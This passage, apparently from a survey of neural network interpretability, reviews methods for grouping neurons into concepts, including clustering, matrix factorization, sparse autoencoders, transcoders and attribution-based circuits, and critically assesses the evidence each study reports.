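Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that each run of their clustering method assigns a neuron to only one group. Neurons that cooperate can therefore end up in different groups, and a neuron that contributes to several groups is counted in just one. They run the method at several levels of coarseness and pool the results, so a neuron can belong to more than one group. *NeurFlow* (2025), a method for image networks, starts from the separate visual patterns that activate each neuron and groups neurons that share a pattern.

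Another option is to cluster the inputs instead of the neurons. Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022), in *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, record a layer's activations for many inputs and group inputs with similar activation vectors. In the three-neuron example, every input with A gives (1, 1, 0), every one with B gives (0, 1, 1), and every one with C gives (1, 0, 1). Clustering these vectors finds all three concepts, even at p = 1/3, where the correlations between neurons are negative. A neuron can be part of any number of patterns.

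Inputs that contain both concept A and concept B form a cluster of their own. Ten concepts that combine freely give 1,024 possible combinations, so clustering inputs should work best when each input has one main concept. The clusters also depend on the scale of each neuron's activations. A neuron that ranges from 0 to 10 affects the distance between two inputs far more than one that ranges from 0 to 1, though the next layer may give the smaller one a larger weight. Bäuerle and colleagues therefore divide each neuron's activations by its largest absolute value, which leaves zero at zero.

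### Groups with the same label

Grouping neurons by label avoids some of these problems, because two neurons can have the same label regardless of how often they are active together. *NeuroCartography* (2021), for example, groups neurons in image classifiers by the similarity of the concepts they detect.

In *HINT* (2022), Wang, Lee and Qi start from a concept and look for its neurons. Their concepts form a hierarchy, from "canine" through "mammal" and "animal" to "whole", which covers animals, plants and people. For each concept, they find the parts of a layer's maps that most affect the network's score for it, then train a linear classifier to distinguish those parts from the parts for other concepts and the background. They score each neuron's contribution to the classifier by its Shapley value, a measure from game theory of the average difference the neuron makes when it joins randomly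 chosen sets of other neurons.

The Shapley value gives credit to neurons that are useful only in combination. In the three-neuron example with concepts that never coincide, no single neuron identifies A exactly, but any two do. A is present exactly when neurons 1 and 2 are both on, or equivalently when either is on and neuron 3 is off. If exact identification is worth 1, each neuron gets a Shapley value of 1/3. Neuron 3 is never active for A, so a neuron can be "responsible" for a concept in this sense without responding to it.

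Wang and colleagues found groups of neurons that overlapped heavily in the image network VGG-19. Neuron 445 contributed to "canine", "carnivore", "mammal", "vertebrate" and "animal", which is unsurprising because these categories are nested. Neuron 199 contributed to both "bird" and "car", and the bird classifier also responded to car wheels.

The groups were tested by using them to locate objects in photographs. A classifier for "animal", built from the highest-ranked neurons in one layer, had to draw a box around a bird. The prediction counted as correct if the overlap between its box and the true box was more than 50% of the total area the two boxes covered (intersection over union, or IoU).

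| Network | Best 10% of neurons | Best 80% of neurons |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 66.6% | 64.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 60.2% | 80.2% |

In VGG-16, about 51 neurons located animals as well as 410 did. In ResNet-50, the useful information was spread more widely. A group's size is partly the researcher's choice, since the scores rank neurons but don't set a cutoff. Wang and colleagues usually took the top ten or twenty.

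#### The same description with different effects

*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) groups neurons by comparing written descriptions of them. The method captions the images that most activate a neuron, has a language model summarise what the captions have in common, and generates new images to choose between the candidate descriptions. Two neurons count as similar if their descriptions have a similarity score of at least 0.8, where identical texts score 1. For practical reasons, each neuron belongs to only one group.

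In a network for aerial photographs, Bai and colleagues removed the neurons whose concepts no other neuron in the layer shared. In one layer, this removed half of the neurons and lowered accuracy from 71.6% to 71.5%. Removing the same number at random lowered it to 69.0%. This suggests that neurons that share a concept matter somewhat more, but the difference is small, and the final classifier was retrained after each removal.

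In a second network, which classified satellite images, Bai and colleagues removed all the neurons in one layer whose descriptions shared a word.

| Word in description | Share of layer removed | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None removed | 0% | 95.26% |
| "Fishing" | 41.65% | 95.26% |
| "Pink" or "purple" | 29.74% | 24.33% |

Removing the neurons labelled "fishing", which made up more than 40% of the layer, did not change the accuracy on any of the ten classes. These neurons may have been inactive on satellite images, since the descriptions also drew on two collections of ordinary photographs. Removing the "pink" and "purple" neurons reduced accuracy on six classes to 0%, but this doesn't show that the network relied on those colours, because removing almost a third of a layer's neurons could disrupt it in many ways. A more informative test would compare this damage with the effect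 of removing equally active neurons that have other labels.

### Shared firing and shared effect

Neurons that are active together can also have different or opposite effects. In the two-neuron network for "exactly one on", h1 and h2 are active together only when both inputs are on, and then h1 raises the output by 2 while h2 lowers it by 2. They form a joint-effect group because their effects cancel, which is not visible from their activations alone.

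In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) tested how often the two kinds of similarity agree. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, analysed the 249 that reached at least 80% accuracy, and clustered the neurons of each hidden layer by eight measures of similarity. Four measures compared neurons by their inputs, such as whether their activations varied together or depended on the same pixels, and four by their effects, such as whether they influenced the same outputs.

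Lange and colleagues found that the input-based measures mostly gave similar clusters to one another, as did the effect-based ones, but the two types of measure agreed little with each other. The researchers had expected all the measures to agree. Training the networks increased agreement between the two types only slightly. Agreement could be higher in other networks or tasks, because these networks were tiny and recognising digits may not have natural parts for neurons to divide between them. Still, the result is a good reason not to infer one kind of similarity from the other.

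They also found that dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, made the clusters much more distinct, the opposite of what they had predicted. They attribute this to dropout turning neurons into near-copies, so that one can fill in when another is missing. A strongly co-active group may therefore be one detector repeated several times, which would make the group more robust than its members but no easier to interpret.

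Shilov and colleagues provide evidence from a much larger network, the language model Llama-3.1-8B. For each prompt, they ranked the neurons in each layer and kept the top five, then formed groups from neurons that repeatedly made these lists together. A group explained a prompt if removing it changed the prediction substantially, while keeping it and removing nearly all the other neurons in the tested layers changed the prediction little. They compared several ways of ranking neurons:

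| Ranking | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Size of activation | 2.7% |
| Activation, rescaled for each neuron | 2.5% |
| Sensitivity of the prediction to the neuron | 6.3% |
| Activation × sensitivity | 9.9% |
| Groups from the row above, members shuffled | 2.9% |

Groups of neurons that were strongly active together did no better than shuffled groups. The shuffled groups were hard to beat because they still consisted of neurons that often influenced predictions. But rescaling the activations did not help, so differences in scale between neurons don't fully explain the failure. Ranking neurons by their estimated effect on the prediction explained more than three times as many prompts.

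## Weighted groups: components, factors and sparse autoencoder features

The neurons in a group can have weights, so that some count for more than others and some count against the concept. To find weighted groups without labels, researchers usually start with a matrix A of activations, which has one row per neuron and one column per input, and approximate it by the product of two other matrices:

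A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z is a pattern, with one weight for each neuron. Each column of Y gives the strengths of all the patterns on one input. The activation vector a for that input is then

a ≈ y₁z₁ + y₂z₂ + … + yₖzₖ

where z₁ is the first pattern and y₁ is its strength. If the patterns (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) have strengths of 2 and 1, for example, the activations are (2, 3, 1).

Principal components, nonnegative factors and sparse autoencoder features all have this form, though some methods also add a constant vector. The methods differ in how they constrain the patterns and strengths.

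### Two exact answers for the same activations

The constraints matter because the activations alone do not determine the patterns. In the three-neuron example, concept A activates neurons 1 and 2, B activates 2 and 3, and C activates 1 and 3. If every input contains exactly one concept, at least two sets of patterns reproduce the activations exactly.

| | Pairs | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns | (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) |
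| Neurons in each pattern | 2 | 1 |
| Patterns active on each input | 1 | 2 |
| Error | 0 | 0 |

More generally, for any invertible matrix R, ZR and R⁻¹Y have the same product as Z and Y, so they fit equally well. Collecting more inputs of the same kind would not help to choose between them.

A method tends to return the pairs if it favours sparse strengths (few patterns active on each input), and the single neurons if it favours sparse patterns (few neurons in each pattern). So when a method returns groups, the reason may be its constraints rather than the network.

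Principal component analysis (PCA) gives neither answer. It subtracts each neuron's average, then finds patterns that account for as much of the remaining variation as possible. The patterns must be at right angles and their strengths uncorrelated. This rules out the pairs, which share neurons and are only 60° apart. It also rules out the single neurons, whose activations have a correlation of −0.5 if the concepts are equally common. PCA could instead return (1, 1, −2) and (1, −1, 0), scaled to length 1. The first separates A from the other two concepts, and the second separates B from C. These two patterns are enough to reproduce all three inputs. However, rotating both within their plane would work just as well, and then neither might match a concept.

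Nonnegative matrix factorization (NMF) allows no negative numbers in Z or Y, so patterns can add up but can't cancel. The pairs and the single neurons both satisfy this constraint, so choosing between them requires another criterion.

### Neuron groups in a single image

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) used NMF to reduce the hundreds of neurons in a layer of GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) to a few groups that a person could take in at once. For one photograph, each neuron produces a map of its activity across the photograph, so the columns of A are positions in the photograph. A layer with 500 neurons and maps of 14 × 14 positions, for example, gives a matrix with 500 rows and 196 columns. Each group has a weight for each neuron and a map of where the group is active.

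NMF suits this network because ReLU leaves no negative activations. Without the non-negativity constraint, the same number of groups could represent the activations more efficiently, but the NMF groups seemed more independent and more meaningful to the researchers, who did not measure either quality.

Each new photograph needs its own factorization, so the groups can summarise what a layer does with that photograph, but they are not a list of the concepts the layer encodes.

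The groups also depend on which matrix one factors. Activations show what the network detected, gradients show what would change its output, and attributions (here, activations multiplied by gradients) show what produced its actual output. A strongly active neuron with no effect on the output could dominate a group derived from activations but would be absent from groups derived from attributions.

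### Concept vectors from a single neuron

O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, start from a neuron that seems to respond to several things and look for a separate direction for each. They used a layer of 2,048 neurons in Inception V3, a later version of the same kind of network. Their method has four steps:

1. Find the 100 images that most activate the neuron.
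2. Compare the whole layer's activation vectors on these images, and cluster the images whose vectors are close together.
3. Remove outliers and any cluster with fewer than five images.
4. Average the activation vectors in each remaining cluster and scale the result to length 1.

Each cluster gives one concept vector, with a weight for every neuron in the layer. Neuron 35 produced one vector for apples and another for sports. It also responded to three images with a net-like pattern, too few to keep. Neuron 16, which responds to many kinds of elliptical shape, produced a single vector.

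The number of vectors a neuron produces depends on how close together the images in a cluster have to be. Neuron 1 responds to underwater images. A strict limit split these into scuba divers and general scenes such as coral, while a looser limit kept them in one cluster. O'Mahony and colleagues suggest that concepts may vary continuously. If so, the number of meanings a neuron has depends partly on the limit the researcher chooses.

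The images in a cluster were much more similar to their concept vector than to the neuron's axis. This is only weak evidence that the vector is the better unit, because the vector is the average of those same images. In a small test, eight people correctly picked out every image that belonged to a different vector. This suggests that the vectors separate images in a way people can see, but the test did not compare the vectors with neurons.

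### Factoring the neurons of a language model

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, factored the activations of MLP neurons, with one column of A for each token. They used semi-nonnegative matrix factorization (SNMF) because these activations can be negative in many language models. SNMF allows a pattern to include negative weights but requires its strength for each token to be zero or positive.

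They also made the patterns sparse. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, each pattern could use only 1% of the neurons, or about 143. Training starts from random numbers and repeats three steps:

1. Keep Y fixed and calculate the patterns that best rebuild A, using Z ← AYᵀ(YYᵀ + λI)⁻¹. The small constant λ keeps the calculation stable.
2. In each pattern, keep the 1% of weights furthest from zero and set the others to zero.
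3. Keep Z fixed and update the strengths by

Y ← Y ⊙ √( ([ZᵀA]₊ + [ZᵀZ]₋Y) / ([ZᵀA]₋ + [ZᵀZ]₊Y) )

Here ⊙ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. [ ]₊ keeps a matrix's positive entries, [ ]₋ keeps the absolute values of its negative entries, and both put zeros elsewhere. The update multiplies each strength by a nonnegative number, so no strength can become negative. With one pattern (1, 1, 0), one input (1, 1, 0) and a starting strength of 0.5, the first update multiplies the strength by √(2/1), raising it to 0.71. The second raises it to 0.84, and further updates approach the correct value of 1.

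Shafran and colleagues trained on only 200 sentences written by GPT-4o-mini, ten for each of 20 concepts. They looked for 100 to 400 patterns per layer. This choice ruled out single neurons as the patterns in advance, because 100 single neurons could not rebuild the activations of 14,336. The experiment can therefore show that groups are useful, but not that the network relies on groups more than on single neurons.

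#### Detecting concepts

The matrix Y shows which tokens each pattern is strongest on. GPT-4o-mini used the strongest ones to describe each pattern, for example as "historical documentation", then wrote five sentences that fit the description and five neutral ones. For each sentence, the researchers took the highest cosine similarity between the pattern and any token's activation vector. They then compared the averages for the two kinds of sentence:

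score = log(average for fitting sentences / average for neutral sentences)

A score of 0.69 means that the first average is twice the second. In the tested layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, more than 75% of the patterns had a positive score, and results were similar in GPT-2 Small. A positive score is weak evidence, since about half of patterns unrelated to their descriptions should also have one. Llama's average score was 2.99 in layer 0 (a ratio of about 20), 0.81 in layer 12 (about 2.2) and 0.48 in layer 31 (about 1.6), so the evidence is more convincing in some layers than in others.

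SNMF did about as well as large public sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the MLP's outputs. It did better than SAEs that Shafran and colleagues trained on the same 200 sentences with the same number of features.

#### Steering

To test whether the patterns affect what a model writes, Shafran and colleagues amplified one at a time while the model continued the words "I think that". They tried each pattern and its negative at seven strengths, generating eight continuations for each setting. GPT-4o-mini rated the continuations from 0 to 2 for how clearly they expressed the concept and, separately, for fluency. The researchers combined the two ratings using the harmonic mean, which is zero if either rating is zero, and used the score from each pattern's best setting.

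SNMF was compared with three alternatives:

- 100 random features from each of the public SAEs
- the small SAEs trained on the same sentences
- difference-in-means, a supervised method that subtracts the average activations on 72 sentences without a concept from the average on 72 sentences with it

SNMF did better than both kinds of SAE at every tested layer of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, and often matched or beat difference-in-means. The comparison did not include GPT-2.

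SNMF's advantage over the public SAEs is more informative than its result against the small SAEs, which had very little training data. Shafran and colleagues say that this made their training unstable. SNMF's own scores were low, even at the best setting. In Llama, its average combined score ranged from 0.10 in layer 0 to 0.45 in layer 23, out of a possible 2. The experiment also didn't test single neurons, so it does not show that groups steer better than the individual neurons in them.

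Smaller groups seemed to steer better than larger ones. When each pattern could use 10% of the neurons instead of 1%, the combined score in layer 23 fell from 0.45 to 0.34, and it fell in the other four layers too. But detection scores were slightly higher for the larger groups in four of six layers. The best group size may depend on whether one wants to recognise a concept or influence the output.

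#### Neurons that related concepts share

A neuron can have a large weight in several patterns, whereas the clustering methods that put each neuron in one group don't allow this overlap. Shafran and colleagues found that in GPT-2, the patterns for the seven days of the week shared a core of neurons, and each day had neurons of its own. The patterns for Saturday and Sunday shared more neurons with each other than with the patterns for the other days.

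They then amplified the core and each day's exclusive neurons separately in GPT-2 Large and measured the change in the score (logit) the model gave to each day's name.

| Neurons amplified | Change for that day | Changes for the other six days |
|---|---|---|
| Monday only | +2.0 | −1.2 to −0.1 |
| Tuesday only | +0.5 | −3.3 to −2.2 |
| Wednesday only | +2.5 | −4.3 to −2.7 |
| Thursday only | +4.5 | −1.7 to +0.6 |
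| Friday only | +1.3 | −2.9 to −1.6 |
| Saturday only | +2.4 | −0.7 to +0.7 |
| Sunday only | +2.6 | −2.0 to −0.4 |
| Shared core | +4.7 to +6.0 for all seven days | |

This is the study's best evidence that the groups are more than a convenient summary. SNMF used only activations, not the model's output, yet the exclusive neurons raised the right day every time and lowered the others in 40 of 42 cases.

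Shafran and colleagues also looked for hierarchies by factoring the patterns themselves, so that specific patterns became sums of broader ones. In GPT-2 Small, the patterns for individual days merged into groups such as the weekend and then into "day of the week". In a wider test, the researchers checked what share of the words that specific patterns promoted most were also among the top 50 words for the broader pattern above them. The average was 46% in Llama-3.1-8B and 37% in Gemma-2-2B, compared with 5% and 0% for unrelated patterns. Some of this overlap is built in, because the method chooses each broad pattern to help rebuild the specific ones, so they are bound to share neurons. The weekday experiment is less affected by this problem.

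### Sparse autoencoders

SNMF finds strengths only for the inputs in its matrix. A sparse autoencoder also learns a rule for calculating them on new inputs. If x is a layer's activation vector, the SAE calculates

f(x) = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

The encoder, with weights W and constants c, produces the strengths f. The decoder adds up the patterns dᵢ, weighted by these strengths, to give x̂, its reconstruction of x. Training lowers the average of

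‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)

where ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared error and λ sets the penalty on the strengths. Each dᵢ has length 1. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by making the patterns longer and the strengths smaller, without making anything sparser.

This penalty is lower for pairs than for single neurons in the three-neuron example. Scaled to length 1, the pattern for A is (0.71, 0.71, 0) and has a strength of 1.41, while representing A with two single-neuron patterns takes strengths of 1 each, for a total of 2. The encoder reads A's strength using different weights, such as (0.71, 0.71, −0.71), which give 1.41 for A and 0 for B or C.

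An SAE usually has more features than the layer has neurons, so it can in principle recover features in superposition. PCA can't do this, because its patterns have to be at right angles.

#### The comparison with neurons in 2023

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) did the most to popularise SAEs with *Towards Monosemanticity*. They trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, and mainly studied an SAE with 4,096 features.

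One feature responded to Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training tokens were in Arabic script, but they made up 81% of the tokens that activated the feature, and 98% of those that activated it at strengths above 5. The feature was spread over many neurons, with 27 weights of at least 0.1 in magnitude, and the three largest were negative. The neuron whose activations correlated best with the feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages that included very little Arabic. Someone examining neurons one at a time would almost certainly have missed this feature.

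Bricken and colleagues chose this example partly because Arabic script is easy to identify automatically, so it is weak evidence about typical features. For a broader comparison, they gave a language model a description of each feature or neuron and had it judge which tokens that feature or neuron made more likely. The model was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%. This test is useful because the SAE was trained only to rebuild activations, not to make its features' effects on the output easy to describe.

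With the SAE's reconstruction in place of the MLP's activations, the transformer kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP provides. With a 131,072-feature SAE, it kept 94.5%.

But there was no obviously correct number of features. With 512 features, one responded to text in Base64. With 4,096, three did. One responded more strongly to letters, one to digits, and one to strings that encode ordinary text. Larger SAEs split them further. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. Shafran and colleagues see their merging of weekdays as the same process in reverse, and suggest that splitting reflects how the model combines neurons. We would also expect both results if dictionary size largely determines how specific the concepts are.

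### Transcoder features that match single neurons

A transcoder has nearly the same equations as an SAE, but its encoder takes the MLP's input and its decoder is trained to produce the MLP's output. It therefore replaces the neurons instead of describing their activations, and its features are not explicitly built from neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) reported that many of these features are nevertheless close copies of single neurons.

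They studied 13 public transcoders for models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, treating the positive and negative sides of each neuron as separate units, each with its own incoming direction. They called a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder weights both had a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. These matches can't be accidents, because unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have similarities near zero.

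Neuron features were a minority of each dictionary but were active much more often than other features. The table gives results for six transcoders. The first two columns of figures are for one layer about two thirds of the way up the model, with a threshold of 0.6. The last column is an average over the upper half of the layers, with a threshold of 0.7.

| Model | Share of dictionary | Share of active features | Share of active features, upper half |
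|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 11.8% | 57.7% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.4% | 64.9% | 34% |

Whether most active features in late layers are neuron features therefore depends on the layer and the threshold. By the stricter measure in the last column, neuron features make up between 14% and 59% of active features, and more than half in seven of the 13 transcoders. The shares were mostly smaller in the lower half of the layers.

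"Copy" is also slightly too strong. A cosine similarity of 0.7 means the neuron's direction accounts for only about half (0.7² = 0.49) of the squared length of the feature's weights. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a typical neuron feature was active about a third as often as its neuron. The feature's other weights could be removing some of the neuron's less relevant activity, which would be an improvement if the neuron is mixed.

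### What changes between training runs

If several solutions fit the data, the random starting values may determine which one a method finds. Shabalin and Piotrowski cite work by Paulo and Belrose in which SAEs trained from different starting values had mostly different features. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's own pair of SAEs, each with 262,144 features, only 4.8% of features had a close match in the other SAE.

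They ran the same test on pairs of TopK transcoders for one layer of Gemma 3 4B. These transcoders keep the 64 strongest features for each token and set the others to zero. They counted a feature as recurring if the other transcoder had a feature with encoder and decoder similarities both above 0.7. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| Dictionary size | Features that recur | Share of these that are neuron features | Neuron features that recur | Other features that recur |
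|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 78% | 94% | 9% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 62% | 89% | 3% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 48% | 91% | 1% |

Increasing the dictionary from 256,000 to a million features added only 1,600 recurring ones. The total number of recurring features is close to 20,480, the number of neurons in the layer counting each side of a neuron separately.

However, this result depends on the training method. Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained JumpReLU transcoders, in which each feature has its own learned threshold. With 262,000 features, about 67,000 recurred, and only 13,000 were neuron features, so at least 80% of the recurring features were something else. The researchers acknowledge that they can't explain what these are. The stronger claim in their abstract, that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP, seems hard to defend for JumpReLU transcoders.

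A likely reason for the difference is that TopK training leaves many features close to their random starting weights. The encoder weights of features that didn't match a neuron had a median similarity of 0.48 with their starting weights, compared with near zero for features that did. In the JumpReLU transcoder whose starting weights were available, most of the active features had moved far from them. Some of the instability may therefore come from incomplete training.

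But better training may not fully remove it. When Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized the encoders with neuron directions, the share of features whose encoder resembled a neuron (similarity above 0.5) rose from 11% to 92%. Training also reached the same loss faster. Very different dictionaries can evidently fit the same MLP about equally well, as the pairs and the single neurons did in the three-neuron example.

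A feature that doesn't recur across dictionaries could still track something real. If a concept varies continuously, like position in a line of text, two dictionaries could divide it at different points and both be useful. But this instability means we can't treat any one dictionary as the list of the network's features.

### What the other features contribute

#### Matching the MLP's computation

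A transcoder can predict an MLP's output correctly but calculate it differently. If two inputs always have the same value, a transcoder could use the second where the MLP uses the first, and its predictions would be correct until somebody changed only one of them.

Shabalin and Piotrowski tested for this with the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each input. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3. The neuron features alone reached the same value, while all the other features together reached about 0.05.

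This measure somewhat favours neurons, because the MLP's Jacobian is a sum with one term per neuron. Suppose m equally important neurons with perpendicular weights make up the whole Jacobian. A transcoder could match it perfectly with m separate features, but a single feature combining all m would reach a similarity of only 1/√m, or 0.71 for a pair. This bias can't easily explain a similarity as low as 0.05 if the other features are small groups of neurons, though it could if they combine hundreds.

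In a second test, the researchers kept only the most active neurons at each token and compared the model's predictions with those it made when a transcoder replaced the MLP. The pruned neurons reproduced the MLP's output less accurately than the transcoder but led to better predictions, which suggests that some of what transcoders learn is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. However, the researchers had trained a linear map to correct the pruned neurons' output, partly to match the original model's predictions. The public transcoders had no such correction, and the pruned neurons did badly without it.

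#### Addition in Llama

Earlier work had traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Removing them cut accuracy from about 94% to 23.6%. In a public dictionary for that layer, Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 features that write to the same part of the output. Of these, 63 closely matched the neurons' outgoing weights, and the other 24 matched less well.

| Features removed | Accuracy on addition |
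|---|---|
| None | 94.3% |
| The 63 close matches | 75.2% |
| The 24 others | No noticeable change |
| All 87 | 30.6% |

They conclude that the 24 features are artefacts of incomplete training. But if those features did nothing, removing all 87 should have left accuracy near 75%. Removing the 24 lowers accuracy only a little on its own but a great deal once the other 63 are gone, so the two sets probably have overlapping functions.

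#### Word pairs and the colour red

Transcoder features were clearly better than neurons at detecting some very specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for detectors of 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security". For each pair, they chose the one feature or neuron that best distinguished the pair from its two words used separately, then checked whether the text that activated it most contained the pair. In Gemma 3 4B, it did for 75.6% of the transcoder features and none of the neurons. In Qwen 3 4B, it did for 21.7% of the features from one transcoder, 2.6% from another, and 0.6% of the neurons. The advantage again depends heavily on how the transcoder was trained.

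On 113 tasks involving more general concepts, including sentiment and the language of a text, the best single neuron was on average a slightly better detector than the best transcoder feature in all eight models tested.

The clearest case for a small weighted group comes from Shabalin and Piotrowski, who gave Gemma 3 4B a prompt to translate the Russian word for "red". No neuron in the layer they examined was specific to red. Three mixed neurons were active, and the transcoder had features that each combined two to four neurons and responded only to red. When such a feature was active, the activations of one of its neurons also formed a cluster separate from those for the neuron's unrelated uses. This suggests that the transcoder had found structure already present in the neurons. However, this is only one example, and Shabalin and Piotrowski remain unsure how far the model itself represents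 the concepts that transcoders add.

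## Groups of neurons found by their joint effect on the output

Most of the weighted groups described so far were found from activations, so they show what a layer detects but not how later layers use it. One can also group neurons by the output they change. A shared effect on the output is stronger evidence that neurons belong together than shared activity is, because neurons are often active on the same inputs even when some of them have no effect on later layers. In the comparison by Shilov and colleagues, groups based on activation did no better than shuffled ones. A claim about effects is also easier to refute, because removing the group should damage a particular output and keeping only the group should preserve it.

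A shared effect is not a shared meaning, however, as the example of the wheel and number-plate neurons showed.

### Estimating each neuron's effect

Removing neurons one at a time takes a separate run of the network for each, so most methods start with an estimate, called an attribution. The simplest one multiplies a neuron's activation hᵢ by the gradient of some output m:

attribution = hᵢ · ∂m/∂hᵢ

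In the two-neuron network with both inputs on, this gives 2 for h1 and −2 for h2. Removing either neuron takes exactly its contribution out of the output, because the output is a weighted sum of the two.

The estimate can fail when one neuron can make up for the loss of another. Suppose a later step computes the smaller of h1 + h2 and 1, and both neurons have an activation of 1. A small change to either one doesn't affect the output, so both attributions are zero. Removing either neuron also changes nothing, but removing both lowers the output from 1 to 0. Attributions are therefore useful for proposing groups, but testing a group requires intervening on all its neurons together.

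### Groups behind an image class

*NeurFlow* works backwards from one class of an image network, such as "bee". For any neuron, it finds the 50 image patches that activate the neuron most. The neuron's "core concept neurons" are the small set in the layer below, usually 16, whose removal would change that list of patches the most. The method then repeats this for each of those neurons, and so on down the network.

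A layer with 512 neurons has about 8 × 10²⁹ possible sets of 16, so the method can't try them all. It ranks the lower neurons by integrated gradients, a form of attribution that averages the gradient while scaling a neuron's activation from zero to its actual value.

Next, the method sorts each neuron's patches into sets that produce similar activations in the layer. If two core neurons have similar sets of patches, they go into the same group. A neuron with several sets can join several groups, which allows for mixed neurons. The link from a lower neuron s to one patch set V of a higher neuron a has the weight

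w = T(a, s, V) / Σ |T(a, s′, V)|

where T is the integrated-gradients score and the sum runs over all the core neurons of a. If three core neurons have scores of 6, 3 and −1, their weights are 0.6, 0.3 and −0.1. If the first two are in the same group, that group's link to the patch set has a weight of 0.9. Links between whole groups are sums of such weights.

The tests used two image networks, ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet. At every layer examined, removing the core neurons changed a neuron's top patches more, on average, than removing random sets of the same size. Another test used the core neurons for 50 classes. Removing them at one late layer of GoogLeNet reduced accuracy to nearly zero, while removing random neurons there had little effect. Keeping only the core neurons preserved accuracy far better than keeping only random ones.

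Random neurons are an easy baseline to beat, though, since many of them may have nothing to do with the class. These tests also evaluate the core neurons as a whole, so they don't show whether the method divides them into the right groups. The same neurons could be just as important if grouped differently.

#### Petals and bees

One application of *NeurFlow* tests individual groups. Other researchers had inferred from image captions that ResNet-50 associates flower petals with the class "bee". In a late layer of that network, *NeurFlow* found groups for pink petals, green background and bees. To measure whether a group's pattern is present in an image, it divides each neuron's activation by that neuron's maximum and takes the geometric mean of the results. One nearly inactive neuron can therefore lower the score sharply. For example, three neurons at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.01 give a score of 0.19,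 while their ordinary average is 0.57.

Most images that the network wrongly classified as bees scored high for the groups of neurons labelled "petals" and "green background". Removing either group changed the predictions to something other than "bee", while removing random neurons barely changed them. This result alone is not good evidence that the labels are correct, because the method had selected the neurons in both groups for their influence on "bee". In a more informative check, the images whose bee score fell most when a group was removed contained petals or green backgrounds, as the labels predict. But some of these images came from the collection of patches that the method had used to define the groups.

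### One cluster or several single neurons

A group can also be a worse target than neurons chosen individually. In *NEAT*, Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025) compared the two in GPT-2 Large. They averaged the model's last-layer activations over 2,000 male-stereotyped sentences, did the same for female-stereotyped sentences, and fed each of the two resulting vectors back into the model. They then estimated how much removing each neuron would change the log-probabilities of masculine words such as "he" and "king", and of feminine words such as "she" and "queen". They labelled neurons "male" if their effect on masculine words most exceeded their effect on feminine words, and "female" if the reverse was true.

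For the comparison, they clustered neurons by how strongly each responded to the averaged vector and removed the cluster with the largest average effect on the target words. They tested whether the model gave more probability to masculine or feminine words after a short biography.

| Neurons removed | Accuracy, men | Accuracy, women |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 95.1% |
| Top "male" neuron | 69.2% | 98.6% |
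| Top 11 "male" neurons | 5.0% | 99.2% |
| Top "female" neuron | 97.6% | 13.9% |
| Top 11 "female" neurons | 96.5% | 2.9% |
| Cluster of 10 | 63.7% | 40.8% |
| Cluster of 100 | 16.8% | 9.7% |

The individually chosen neurons affected one gender at a time, while the clusters lowered accuracy for both. But this is mainly evidence against grouping neurons by how strongly they activate, which is how the clusters were formed. The 11 neurons at the top of a list also form a group, chosen by their effect on the output.

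Even the selective results are weaker evidence than they may seem. Removing the top "male" neurons made the model assign higher probability to feminine words for almost everyone. The removal apparently gave the model a strong feminine default rather than erasing its information about men in particular.

The cluster results are harder to explain. Each answer is either "male" or "female", so a model that had lost all information about gender would get about half of the answers right. With 100 neurons removed, the average was 13%, which would mean the model usually gave the opposite of the right answer. Lost information alone can't produce this, so I would not rely much on the comparison until someone repeats it.

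### Small circuits in language models

A circuit is a small set of components that does most of the work on one task. Arora and colleagues looked for circuits of MLP neurons that make verbs agree with their subjects in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The athlete that the managers", for example, the model should prefer "like" to "likes". They measured m, the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the wrong one, and judged each circuit by two numbers:

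faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m of the full model − m with nothing)

completeness = (m without the circuit − m with nothing) / (m of the full model − m with nothing)

"With nothing" means that every component has its average activation, as do the components left out of a circuit. Suppose m is 5 for the full model, 1 with nothing, 4.2 with only the circuit, and 1.4 without the circuit. Then faithfulness is 0.8 and completeness is 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a low completeness score is good, despite the name.

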